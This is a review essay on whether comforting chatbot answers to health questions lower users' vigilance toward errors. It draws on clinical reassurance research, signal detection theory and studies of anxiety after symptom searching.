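# Reassuring chatbot answers to health questions and how carefully users check them

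## What reassurance, vigilance and checking mean

People who notice a symptom often want both to find out what it is and to stop worrying about it. Many now ask a chatbot. The answer may be comforting, sound authoritative, or both, and it may also contain a mistake. The question is whether the comfort or the authority makes the mistake harder to notice. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from doctors and psychologists, who studied reassurance long before chatbots existed.

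A woman finds a small lump in her armpit and describes it to a chatbot. The answer acknowledges that finding a lump is frightening, explains that most such lumps are swollen glands or cysts, lists more worrying signs, and advises her to see a doctor if the lump is still there in three months. Suppose this is all correct except the interval, and someone with a lump like hers should see a doctor within two weeks. The three-month interval is then an embedded error, meaning a wrong or missing statement in an otherwise sound and plausible answer. It is also false reassurance, meaning reassurance that the facts do not justify, even though the statement about glands and cysts is true. GPnotebook's *Reassurance and explanation*, a reference page for doctors, lists lumps, chest pain and headache among the potentially sinister signs that call for exploring a patient's fears, and warns that inappropriate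 reassurance is dangerous.

### Affective and cognitive reassurance

"Reassurance" can mean something a carer does or something a patient feels, and Akyirem, Salifu and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative review of the use of the concept of reassurance*, found that the term remains poorly defined in nursing. Clinical researchers usually start from a 2008 definition by Linton, McCracken and Vlaeyen, which Holt and Pincus (2016) quote in *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance*. It describes reassurance as taking place between a concerned patient and a caregiver who intends to reduce worry, and as succeeding only if the patient "changes his/her behavior, understanding or thoughts". The requirement of intent fits a chatbot badly, since it is hard to say what a program intends, but the test of success fits well enough. Even a kindly worded answer has failed to reassure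 if a user reads "try not to worry" and goes on worrying exactly as before.

*Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) sorts what practitioners say and do into two kinds of reassurance, which makes its scheme easier to apply to text. Affective reassurance includes warmth, empathy, a show of confidence and generic statements such as "I don't think you should worry". Cognitive reassurance includes explaining symptoms, explicitly ruling out serious disease, discussing prognosis and future care, and making sure the patient has understood. In a chatbot's answer, affective reassurance is words or manner that make a worried person feel calmer or cared for, whether or not they learn anything. Cognitive reassurance is explanation that lowers worry by changing what the person understands about the problem.

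The sympathy at the start of the lump answer is affective reassurance, and the explanation of glands and cysts is cognitive. The three-month interval is also cognitive, since it tells the woman something about her situation and calms her because she believes it. A wrong explanation can reassure cognitively just as well as a right one, so cognitive reassurance is not necessarily safe.

In practice, cognitive and affective reassurance occur together. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, a pilot study of people with long-term conditions, counted an average of 3.77 cognitive and 1.5 affective utterances of spontaneous reassurance per consultation. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, Holt, Mansell and colleagues (2017) divide affective reassurance into implicit (listening and showing interest) and explicit (a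 generic statement that there is nothing serious to worry about). The distinction is useful for chatbot answers because, unlike an expression of sympathy, "this is nothing serious" is a claim about the user's health that may be false.

The distinction between affective and cognitive reassurance goes back to *Medical reassurance and patients' responses* (Coia and Morley, 1998). As Pincus and colleagues summarise the paper's theory, affective reassurance works quickly but wears off, while cognitive reassurance takes longer but lasts. The two also exclude each other in this theory, because once comfort has taken effect, the patient has too little motivation or capacity left to process an explanation. Pincus and colleagues examined 16 observational studies with this theory in mind. Such studies can show that reassurance is associated with later outcomes, but not that it caused them. The outcomes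 were measures such as satisfaction, symptoms and further use of health care, so the review bears on whether comfort keeps patients from processing an explanation, but is only indirect evidence on whether it makes them less likely to doubt what they are told.

### Anxiety at the moment and lasting health anxiety

State anxiety is how anxious a person feels at the moment of measurement. In *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014) measured momentary worry in Dutch general practices by asking patients, before and after the consultation, to rate from 0 to 10 how worried they were "at this moment" about their health problem. Among the 21 patients they later interviewed, ratings before the consultation ranged from 0 to 10, and the one patient with a breast lump gave a 10.

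Health anxiety is a fairly lasting tendency to worry about having or getting a serious illness. *Health anxiety and healthcare costs in Japanese individuals* describes it as a habit of misreading bodily symptoms, medical information and other health news as evidence of serious disease. Researchers often measure it with the Short Health Anxiety Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire designed so that scores don't depend on how ill a person is. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, gave it to ten patients with health anxiety and ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The health anxiety group had a mean score of 31.0 and the OCD group 13.2, although the groups did not differ significantly on two questionnaires about general anxiety.

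The woman with the lump may have no such tendency and still be terrified tonight. A kind answer could lower her state anxiety within a minute. It could do the same for someone with severe health anxiety without changing the underlying tendency.

### Two behaviours that both look like checking

Verification means checking an answer against another source. After reading the answer, the woman might open a health service's website and look up how soon to see a doctor about a lump. Reassurance seeking means asking again, or checking the body again, to relieve worry. She might type "so it's probably nothing?" into the same conversation, then press the lump again to feel whether it has grown. People would call both behaviors "checking", and a log of her evening would show activity either way, but she could have learned that three months was wrong only from the website.

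Halldorsson and Salkovskis define excessive reassurance seeking as approaching someone who seems to have information that could relieve a threat, in order to feel more certain of being safe. Their participants turned to relatives, doctors, the internet and books. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health* quotes a definition in which the person also asks repeatedly for information they have already received. Cyberchondria is an online form of this pattern, in which people keep searching for health information despite the distress that accompanies the searching.

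The same answer can reduce verification and increase reassurance seeking. The chatbot's answer about the lump calms the woman, so she sees no reason to look up the three-month interval it gave. By the next evening she is worried again. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes the relief from reassurance as temporary, at least in that disorder. She asks again, and the chatbot repeats the same interval. She may do this five times in a week without ever checking whether the interval is correct. A researcher who counted follow-up questions would wrongly conclude that the answer had made her more careful.

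Putting the same question to a second chatbot, or asking the first one "are you sure?", can be a way to check the answer or to seek reassurance, and the person may not know which. It is more likely to be checking if it could have exposed an error and if the person would have welcomed a less comforting reply.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis separate both behaviours from support seeking, which aims at encouragement or help in coping with distress rather than at finding out whether there is any danger. A chatbot could offer that kind of comfort ("waiting for an appointment is hard") without saying whether a lump is harmless. Their participants with health anxiety, however, wanted certainty and did not report seeking support.

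### Vigilance

Vigilance is readiness to doubt an answer and look for errors in it. Unlike verification, it is a state of mind. The woman could be vigilant without leaving the page, for instance by noticing that one sentence of the answer contradicts another. She could also look up every medical answer out of habit, without doubting any of them.

The idea of vigilance comes mainly from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), who argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed by others. Vigilance in their sense is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch each other, mostly unconsciously, and become more alert when somebody walks erratically. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are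 vigilant*, later defended the account against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, but that dispute is about whether vigilance keeps speakers honest and does not affect the definition.

Researchers disagree about how alert people are to begin with. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues held that people first accept what they hear and examine it only afterwards, if at all. In their experiment, participants read invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and that people put little effort into vigilance on matters that do not concern them. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005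 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

Few statements matter more to the woman than those about her lump, so on Sperber's account she should start out fairly alert. Anyone who thinks that reassurance dulls scrutiny has to explain how it overcomes this alertness.

A lack of information with which to judge the answer may be part of the explanation. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content. A reliable source must be competent, so that it has true information, and benevolent, so that it means to share it. Judging both afresh for each topic takes effort, so people commonly rely on general impressions. A fluent and kind answer seems both competent and benevolent, but neither impression is evidence about whether the interval is right. The woman can judge the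 content only by noticing a clash with something she already believes, and if she has no idea how soon to have a lump examined, she has no such belief for three months to clash with.

### Sensitivity and criterion

How often a person objects to answers is a poor measure of vigilance. She may object rarely because she can't tell good answers from bad ones, or because she needs to feel very suspicious before she says anything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect inaccurate AI outputs.

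Let the signal be a wrong answer. Each answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some right answers sound odd and some wrong ones sound fine. The reader objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Write H for the share of wrong answers she flags and F for the share of right answers she flags by mistake. The usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

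d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and measures how well the reader tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold for calling an answer wrong, relative to the midpoint between the two centres. With a higher c, she must be more suspicious before she objects, so she objects less often.

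Suppose one user flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Then z(H) is 0.2533 and z(F) is −0.8416, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. A second and a third user each flag 35% of wrong answers, but the second flags 7% of right ones and the third flags 20%.

| User | H (wrong answers flagged) | F (right answers flagged) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
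| Second | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The second user can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the first but objects less often. The third misses exactly as many errors as the second, but mostly because right and wrong answers have become harder for them to tell apart. A study that recorded only missed errors could not distinguish these two users, who may need different help. A prompt to be more suspicious would suit the second user. It would make the third object more often too, but to many right answers as well as wrong ones.

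A high criterion is not always a fault. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the first user misses 40 errors and raises 180 needless objections, while the second misses 65 and raises 63. Which user does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the lump example, a needless objection takes a few minutes on a website, while a missed error could delay a diagnosis by months, so the first user's habits look preferable.

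Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the same measures to ten datasets on people taking AI advice, some of them medical, with more than 41,000 human decisions. They treat correct advice as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. People were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect. They adopted correct advice that contradicted their own judgment only 34% of the time, and they kept their own correct judgment 80% of the time when the advice against it was wrong. In these tasks, people tended to resist the advice too much. But they had a judgment of their own to defend, and the woman with the lump has come to the chatbot because she doesn't have one.

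### The claim in four premises, and two routes through it

The worry about comforting answers breaks down into four premises:

1. Chatbot answers about symptoms lower the anxiety of the people who read them.
2. That relief, or the tone itself, reduces scrutiny.
3. Errors then pass that the user would otherwise have caught.
4. Such errors are common enough, or serious enough, to matter.

No experiment appears to have tested the whole chain, and evidence for one premise does little to support the others. The premise that the user would otherwise have caught the error is easy to overlook. If the woman had no way of knowing that three months was too long, and would not have looked it up in any mood, the wrong answer harmed her but her relief made no difference. Showing that reassurance did the damage requires comparing reassured users with similar users who were not reassured. *AI advice suppresses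 people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) makes a comparison like this, between people with and without AI advice. In one of its experiments, when nothing was at stake, those with advice got about 18 percentage points fewer questions right and were 46 points more confident on a 100-point scale. This shows that overreliance, accepting an AI answer that is wrong, can leave people worse off than having no answer, but it does not isolate comfort as the reason.

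The premise about scrutiny contains two mechanisms. In one, the answer calms the woman, so she stops looking for problems. Coia and Morley's theory is the closest clinical parallel, although it concerns patients who fail to absorb a good explanation rather than users who fail to question a flawed one. There is also a reasonable case that calm has the opposite effect. Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus (2022), in *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, argue that high anxiety makes it harder for patients to process information and make good choices. If so, a calmer reader might examine the answer better, and her d′ could rise even as her criterion did.

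The other route is through tone. Warmth (the degree to which an answer's style signals friendliness and good intent) or a confident, expert manner may lead the reader to infer that the source is competent and to check it less. This could happen without any change in her anxiety, so this route does not depend on the first premise. Experiments that vary warmth bear on it directly. Interviews by Giroldi and colleagues suggest how it might work with doctors. Patients named trust in the doctor's expertise and a supportive relationship as separate sources of reassurance, and said that both helped them accept what the doctor told them. The doctors in those consultations did not expect serious disease, so accepting their word was probably sensible, but the patients would have accepted a wrong interval as readily as a right one. Holt and colleagues also raise the possibility that affective reassurance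 builds trust and so improves the uptake of information, which helps the patient only if the information is sound.

The routes lead to different predictions. If reassurance lowers vigilance through the user's feelings, anything that calms the woman should make her less vigilant, including a breathing exercise with no medical content, and a user who was never worried should be unaffected. If it works through the answer's tone, a calm user should be as susceptible as a frightened one, and a stern, expert-sounding answer that alarmed the woman should also make her less likely to question the three months.

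## How looking up symptoms changes anxiety

Comforting answers may make people less watchful by calming them, but only if the answers do calm them. Researchers have studied search engines for much longer than chatbots, so this section starts with web search, although the comparison is imperfect. A search about a lump in the armpit returns links, some about swollen glands and some about lymphoma, and the reader chooses which to open. A chatbot returns one explanation, with the possible causes already in some order.

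### Web search calms some people and alarms others

In 2009 the Microsoft researchers Ryen White and Eric Horvitz published a survey of 515 of the company's employees. Of these, 38.5% said online health information had made them anxious, and 50.3% said looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. The same person could give both answers, for example after a reassuring search about a rash and a frightening one about a headache. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a 2017 review of 32 studies by Mueller, Jay and colleagues, discusses this survey alongside one of clinic patients, in which 77% reported no change in anxiety, 21% were more anxious and only 2% were less so.

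Other surveys differ just as widely on how many people feel anxious when they look up symptoms. *eHealth literacy in emergency care*, a scoping review, reports that Cocco and colleagues found that 39.9% of participants became anxious or worried while searching, whereas Malik and colleagues found that about 70% often or always felt anxious after researching symptoms.

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. Someone whose worry rises briefly and then falls below its starting point has "become anxious while searching", but would count as reassured in a survey that asked about the overall change. Surveys of clinic patients also miss people who stayed home because the web reassured them, so the 2% in the clinic survey probably underestimates how often searching brings relief.

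All these surveys rely on memory. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) instead questioned people immediately before and after a search. They gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 short case descriptions, ranging from problems that need no doctor to emergencies such as a heart attack, and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses, chose how urgently to seek care, and rated on a five-point scale how nervous, anxious or on edge they would be. They then searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

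Mean anxiety was 3.3 out of 5 both before and after searching, and confidence also stayed the same. The share of participants who listed the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Triage, the choice of how soon and where to seek care, did not improve, with 74.5% choosing correctly before searching and 74.1% afterwards.

The unchanged mean anxiety score of 3.3 is equally evidence against the idea that searching usually frightens people and the idea that it usually calms them. But it doesn't show how many individuals changed. The mean would still have been 3.3 if a fifth of participants had moved up one point on the scale and another fifth had moved down one. White and Horvitz's survey suggests that something like this may happen.

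Studies of imagined symptoms may also underestimate how much looking up symptoms changes real fear. Levine and Mehrotra's participants did take severity into account, with average anxiety of 2.6 for the mildest cases and 3.9 for emergencies. But they were predicting how anxious they would be, rather than reporting how anxious they felt at the time (state anxiety). Nobody's relative was in danger, so a comforting web page had little actual fear to relieve. A frightening page also had less fear to intensify, because participants had no pain or lump of their own to notice after closing the browser. They may also have repeated their first rating because the imagined illness had not changed.

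A trial with real patients avoids these problems. In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) recruited 300 people with new, non-urgent symptoms who were waiting in an emergency department. They randomly assigned each person to Google with its health features on, Google with those features off, or no search. Some of the researchers worked at Google.

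Later papers give conflicting accounts of anxiety in the trial. Levine and Mehrotra cite it as evidence that searching was not associated with increased anxiety. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* describes anxiety as significantly lower among people who did not search or who used the version with health features, which directed them to information approved by physicians. That would mean plain Google left patients more anxious than not searching. If the second account is right, anxiety depends more on what people find than on whether they search. These patients were about to see a doctor, which probably limited how much a web page could frighten or comfort them.

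### Health anxiety and the order of results

Searching for symptoms seems to leave people with health anxiety feeling worse than others. *Position* (2025), a critique of overcautious health answers from chatbots, cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt more relief. An average across both groups could therefore show little change.

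One possible reason is that they search differently. White and Horvitz used the term "query escalation" for a shift from searching for a common symptom, such as a headache, to searching for a serious and unlikely cause, such as cancer. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that 5.3% of medical queries in White and Horvitz's search logs escalated in this way. The logs did not record how people felt, but Singh and Brown measured anxiety in a laboratory study, where about 60% of participants escalated at least once. Escalation was associated with higher anxiety whatever a person's level of health anxiety, and highly health-anxious people were more likely to escalate.

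This suggests that health-anxious people may fare worse partly because they reach more frightening pages, not only because they react more strongly to the same page. But the participants chose their own searches, so some may have escalated because they were growing more anxious.

In an experiment reviewed by Mueller and colleagues, Lauckner and Hsieh showed 274 students different versions of a search results page. Serious illnesses appeared near the top or bottom, and either often or rarely. Placement affected how likely students thought they were to have the serious illness, and frequency affected how severe the results seemed. Students who thought the illness more likely or the results more severe also tended to feel more frightened and overwhelmed. The students were not searching about symptoms that worried them, but the experiment is still better evidence of cause than the surveys, because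 the researchers decided what each student saw.

Real searchers may see an even more alarming selection of results. Mueller and colleagues found that people viewed only the top results and interacted more with those that mentioned serious conditions. A chatbot makes part of this selection for the user. An answer about a lump that begins with swollen glands and mentions lymphoma in its last paragraph may well frighten the user less than the same facts in reverse order.

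*Online Health Information Seeking for Self and Child* (Kubb and Foran, 2022) came closer to ordinary searching. Kubb and Foran asked 46 parents in Austria to spend up to 15 minutes looking up a recent symptom of their own or their child's. For each parent, they chose the symptom that seemed most worrying and most likely to recur. Parents with higher health anxiety had less successful searches (rs = −0.39), and less successful searches went with more stress afterwards (rs = −0.33). The rank correlation rs runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely people's order on one scale follows their order on another. The stress result fits the idea that people calm down when they find an answer, but a stressed parent might also have rated the same search as less successful.

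### What the cyberchondria correlation leaves open

Cyberchondria correlates strongly with health anxiety. Schenkel and colleagues combined seven studies with 3,069 participants and found a correlation of 0.63, which means the two measures share about 40% of their variance. McMullan and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.62 in an earlier meta-analysis of ten studies.

Some of that overlap comes from the questionnaires. The Cyberchondria Severity Scale, the standard 33-item measure, includes items about stress, worry and panic during health searches. People who worry a lot about illness will tend to score highly on these items as well as on a health anxiety questionnaire. The most common definition of cyberchondria, by Starcevic and Berle, has a similar problem. It describes searching that is driven by health anxiety and that "only amplifies such distress or anxiety", so a search that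 calmed someone down would not count as cyberchondria.

Even with perfect measures, a correlation of 0.63 could arise because anxious people search more, because searching makes people anxious, or because something else increases both. Intolerance of uncertainty, a strong dislike of not knowing, may be one such factor, and several studies have linked it to cyberchondria. An undiagnosed illness could also give a person good reason to worry and to search.

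The correlation also compares different people, whereas the first premise is about change within one person over a few minutes. The most health-anxious people could have the highest cyberchondria scores even if every search calmed them for an hour. Schenkel and colleagues take a similar view. They describe searching as a safety behaviour, something a person does to ward off a feared outcome, and argue that people keep doing it because it occasionally brings relief. Starcevic and Berle hold that searching raises anxiety even in the short term. If Schenkel and colleagues are right, a health-anxious reader is sometimes calm when she needs to question the answer, and relief could explain why she misses an error. If Starcevic and Berle are right, she is more frightened than before, and relief cannot explain any error she misses.

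### What happens after a chatbot's answer

Chatbots could make this anxiety better or worse. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* notes that chatbots give fast, fluent and personal replies and make it easy to ask again, which might draw anxious users into more searching. It adds that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

The most encouraging evidence for the first premise comes from a hospital pilot trial, *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomised 60 patients who were about to have a knee replaced to either a conventional consent discussion with a surgeon or one in which the doctor also used ChatGPT to answer questions. Fifty-five patients completed the study. The main measure was the anxiety part of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression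 Scale (HADS-A), which runs from 0 to 21.

| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| HADS-A on admission | 13.52 | 13.43 |
| HADS-A after consent, before surgery | 10.48 | 12.75 |
| Fall in score | 3.04 | 0.68 |

The difference before surgery was statistically significant (P = .04), and anxiety was also lower with ChatGPT on two other scales. One was a rating from 1 to 10, which is closer to a measure of state anxiety than HADS-A, which covers the past week. Ratings averaged 5.40 with ChatGPT and 6.71 without it. The groups still differed on both HADS-A and the 1-to-10 rating five days after surgery.

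A doctor listened to each patient's question, shortened it to 20 words or fewer, checked ChatGPT's answer and explained it, so patients never used the chatbot on their own. The trial therefore compares a doctor alone with a doctor who has a chatbot, and much of the relief may have come from the doctor's checking. Patients also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people rate their own feelings. They already had a diagnosis and a date for surgery, and wanted to know how long an artificial knee lasts or how soon they would walk. That is a different situation from wondering whether a lump is cancer.

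Three orthopaedic surgeons rated ChatGPT's replies to the ten most common questions without knowing their source, and gave them full marks for accuracy. The trial is some evidence that accurate, supervised explanations calm people, but the replies had too few errors to test well whether patients would notice them.

Madfa, Alshammari and colleagues' *Evaluating the effectiveness of an artificial intelligence–based chatbot for reducing dental anxiety* (2026) reports a larger study in which 415 adults at dental clinics in Saudi Arabia used a chatbot themselves for 10 to 15 minutes before treatment. The chatbot explained procedures, suggested ways of coping and offered emotional support. Before the chat, 186 patients (45%) were very or extremely anxious about having an injection in the gum, compared with 48 (12%) immediately afterwards.

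That is a striking drop, but the study had no control group. Patients might have settled down after a quarter of an hour in the waiting room anyway, and people who have just used a tool meant to reduce anxiety may feel they should report less of it. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the overall results, after the chat, 5 patients were extremely anxious about sitting in the waiting room, but the breakdown by education lists 17 among postgraduates alone. The study supports the claim that anxiety can fall after people use a chatbot built to calm them, but the size of the fall deserves little weight.

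Neither study shows what happens when people take their own health questions to an ordinary chatbot at home. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China to keep diaries of such use for four weeks. All described emotional support from the chatbot, and more than half of the daily entries mentioned it. Much of this support was cognitive reassurance. One patient, who was anxious about often feeling dizzy, felt reassured when the chatbot explained the causes and possible effects of low blood pressure and when to seek care. Another patient contrasted the chatbot, on the day of her operation, with friends, who could offer kind words but no specific advice.

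Other entries describe the opposite effect. One patient learned from a chatbot that an ear infection could affect the cranial nerves, and wrote that it "made my condition sound so serious". Another, who was already feeling unwell, felt worse after getting a rambling answer. Patients were generally happier with answers about diet, exercise and recovery than with answers to specialised medical questions. This counts somewhat against the first premise, because a question about an unexplained symptom is more like a specialised medical question than one about diet, exercise or recovery.

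The diaries show that an answer can bring relief or alarm, sometimes to the same person. They cannot show how often each occurred, because patients chose what to write about and the diaries contain no anxiety ratings from before and after each answer. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one author's three-year record of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, similarly reports that an answer could ease fear or set off another round of checking.

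Chatbot answers are not always comforting, either. *Position* reports how Google AI Overview and Perplexity, two tools that write answers from web sources, replied to a worried question about the complications of a medical procedure. Its authors thought both replies were likely to add to health anxiety unnecessarily, but they did not measure the effect on readers.

### Trust and anxiety in the Polish survey

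In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, recruited almost entirely through Instagram. The 519 who had used AI before a medical visit rated from 1 to 5 how much AI information had increased their health-related anxiety. The median rating was 4 and the mean was 3.75, with means of 4.06 for women and 3.41 for men.

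The answers suggest that AI made these people more anxious, but the question was about increases in anxiety, so it was poorly suited to recording relief. The survey also included only people who had used AI before a visit, which skews the sample towards those whom the answer had failed to reassure. The respondents were much younger than the Polish population and were recalling past experiences. The survey is a good reason not to assume that chatbots usually calm people, but it does not show how often they frighten them.

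Respondents also rated their trust in AI from 1 to 5, and those with more trust reported smaller increases in anxiety (rs = −0.538), a fairly strong association for two single questions. Wójcik and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the chatbot calms people who believe it. A person who finds the source credible can take comfort from "this is probably harmless", while a sceptic keeps worrying after reading the same sentence.

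But trust should also make bad news more frightening. If most answers had been alarming, people who trusted them should have reported larger increases in anxiety, and the correlation would have been positive. The explanation works only if trusting respondents received, or remembered, mainly comforting answers. The survey did not collect the answers, but people's behavior suggests a mix of comforting and alarming ones. Of the 519, 52.2% had booked a visit sooner after using AI, and 27.7% had at some point given up a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one.

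Anxiety could also lower trust. If a chatbot mentions cancer and a user worries all weekend before her doctor finds a harmless cyst, she may well conclude that AI is unreliable. Enough experiences like hers would produce the same negative correlation even if chatbots calmed nobody. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the correlation, since respondents described their anxiety a few questions before they rated their trust.

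Age is a third possible explanation. Among people who had used AI for health questions, average trust was 4.21 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over, and the rank correlation between age and trust was −0.758. If older respondents also had more worrying symptoms, age could make trust and anxiety negatively correlated even if neither affected the other.

If age were the only link between trust and anxiety, the correlation between them would roughly equal the product of their correlations with age. Age has a correlation of −0.758 with trust, so it would need a correlation of about 0.71 with reported increases in anxiety to produce the observed −0.538. That would be a very strong relationship for a single survey question, so age probably explains only part of the association. Differences in temperament, or in how serious people's symptoms were, could explain more of it.

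### Chatbots compared with search engines

The most useful study for the first premise would randomly assign worried people to a chatbot or a search engine and measure their state anxiety before and after. Trials with nearly this design have focused on accuracy. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, randomised 6,360 people to the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. As in Levine and Mehrotra's study, each participant read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, looked for information and answered again. The main questions in its registration concern diagnosis and the choice of care. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial comparing three chatbots with whatever source people preferred, again with accuracy as the outcome.

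Diagnostic accuracy is a poor measure of anxiety. Levine and Mehrotra's participants got better at diagnosis but became no calmer on average, and a wrong answer can calm someone who believes it. Asking participants how anxious they feel, both before and after the search, would make trials like these much more informative, especially if the participants had symptoms of their own.

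## What people do after they have been reassured

A chatbot's answer may calm the woman with the lump in the evening, but the calm may wear off by morning. She might then ask again, look up the three-month interval, or put the lump out of her mind until the three months are over. Researchers have followed patients for up to a year after a doctor reassured them, and these studies are the closest guide to what might happen after a chatbot's answer.

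### The reassurance cycle

Much of this research builds on Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*. They studied hypochondriasis, an older diagnosis for a persistent, mistaken belief in serious illness, and proposed that seeking reassurance and checking the body help to keep the fear going. Warwick (1998), in *Cognitive therapy in the treatment of hypochondriasis*, describes the process in more detail. In outline, it runs as follows:

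1. A person notices something harmless, such as a headache, and takes it as a sign of a brain tumour.
2. She becomes anxious, pays closer attention to the headache, and asks someone whether she is ill.
3. The answer brings relief.
4. Doubt returns, because she still believes that physical symptoms always mean physical illness.
5. She asks again, and more readily, because asking brought relief last time.

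People ask again because of negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Warwick compares reassurance seeking to the rituals of OCD, which also bring relief and maintain the problem. Treatment therefore involves withholding reassurance, and relatives learn to reply, "Hospital instructions are that I should not answer such questions."

Patients also test their beliefs for themselves. One woman was 90% convinced that her headaches meant a brain tumour. After she and her therapist tensed their face and scalp muscles for several minutes, she developed a similar headache, and her conviction fell to 50%. She could use what she had learned the next time a headache came on, without having to ask anybody.

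The direct tests of the whole cycle are small. Salkovskis and Warwick measured the short- and long-term effects of medical reassurance in two patients and found that both fitted the model. Warwick and colleagues later randomised 32 people to 16 sessions of cognitive-behavioural therapy or a waiting list, and the treated group improved more on almost every rating. But one therapist gave all the treatment, which combined several methods, so the trial can't show that withholding reassurance made the difference. Warwick also notes that some psychiatrists reject the idea that repeated reassurance makes hypochondriasis worse and recommend reassuring patients regularly.

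### How long the relief lasts

There is better evidence that relief comes and then fades, at least for some people. Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, recruited 60 people who were about to have their stomach examined with a camera. The doctor found nothing serious in 50 of them and told them so. These patients rated their worry, and how strongly they believed that something was seriously wrong, before the consultation, immediately afterwards, and again after a day, a week, a month and a year.

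Patients worried less and believed less strongly that they were ill immediately after they were reassured. But in the third of patients with the highest health anxiety, both worry and belief in illness returned to near their original levels within 24 hours and stayed there for the rest of the year. The other patients were still less worried a month later.

These anxious patients had come to doubt a correct result, so their doubt did not come from noticing an error. A chatbot user who reacted in the same way would reject good and bad answers alike by the next morning. In signal detection terms, her criterion for rejecting an answer would have dropped without any gain in sensitivity.

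The study did not record whether patients asked anyone again. It also had no comparison group that went without reassurance, so the anxious patients might have returned to their usual level of worry even without it. The groups were small, and the researchers chose some of their analyses after seeing the results.

Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, recorded what doctors said to 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. They measured the patients' state anxiety before a consultation, straight after it, a week later and just before the next one. Doctors gave reassurance in 97% of the 190 consultations. Anxiety fell after the first consultation but had returned to its starting level by the second. The immediate fall was unrelated to the amount or kind of reassurance, so some of the relief may have come just from having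 the appointment over.

Doctors sometimes offered reassurance, such as "you look well", before the patient had raised any concern. Patients who received more of this reassurance tended to be more anxious by the next appointment (P = .04), but the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors (P = .12). The rise in anxiety occurred mainly in patients who were the most anxious to begin with. Similarly anxious patients who heard fewer such remarks became less anxious.

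This is weak evidence that reassurance can backfire, and it doesn't fit the cycle well. Unprompted comfort does not reward asking, so on Salkovskis and Warwick's account it should be the least likely kind to keep the cycle going. Stark and colleagues point out that such comfort comes before the doctor knows what the patient is afraid of. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it said "this is usually nothing to worry about" before asking anything about the lump.

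The last measurement also came just before a hospital appointment, when dread of the visit could have raised anxiety. Stark and colleagues counted every mention of a symptom as reassurance seeking. Patients with more health anxiety mentioned more symptoms, but people in remission from cancer ought to mention a new pain, because it could be a sign of relapse.

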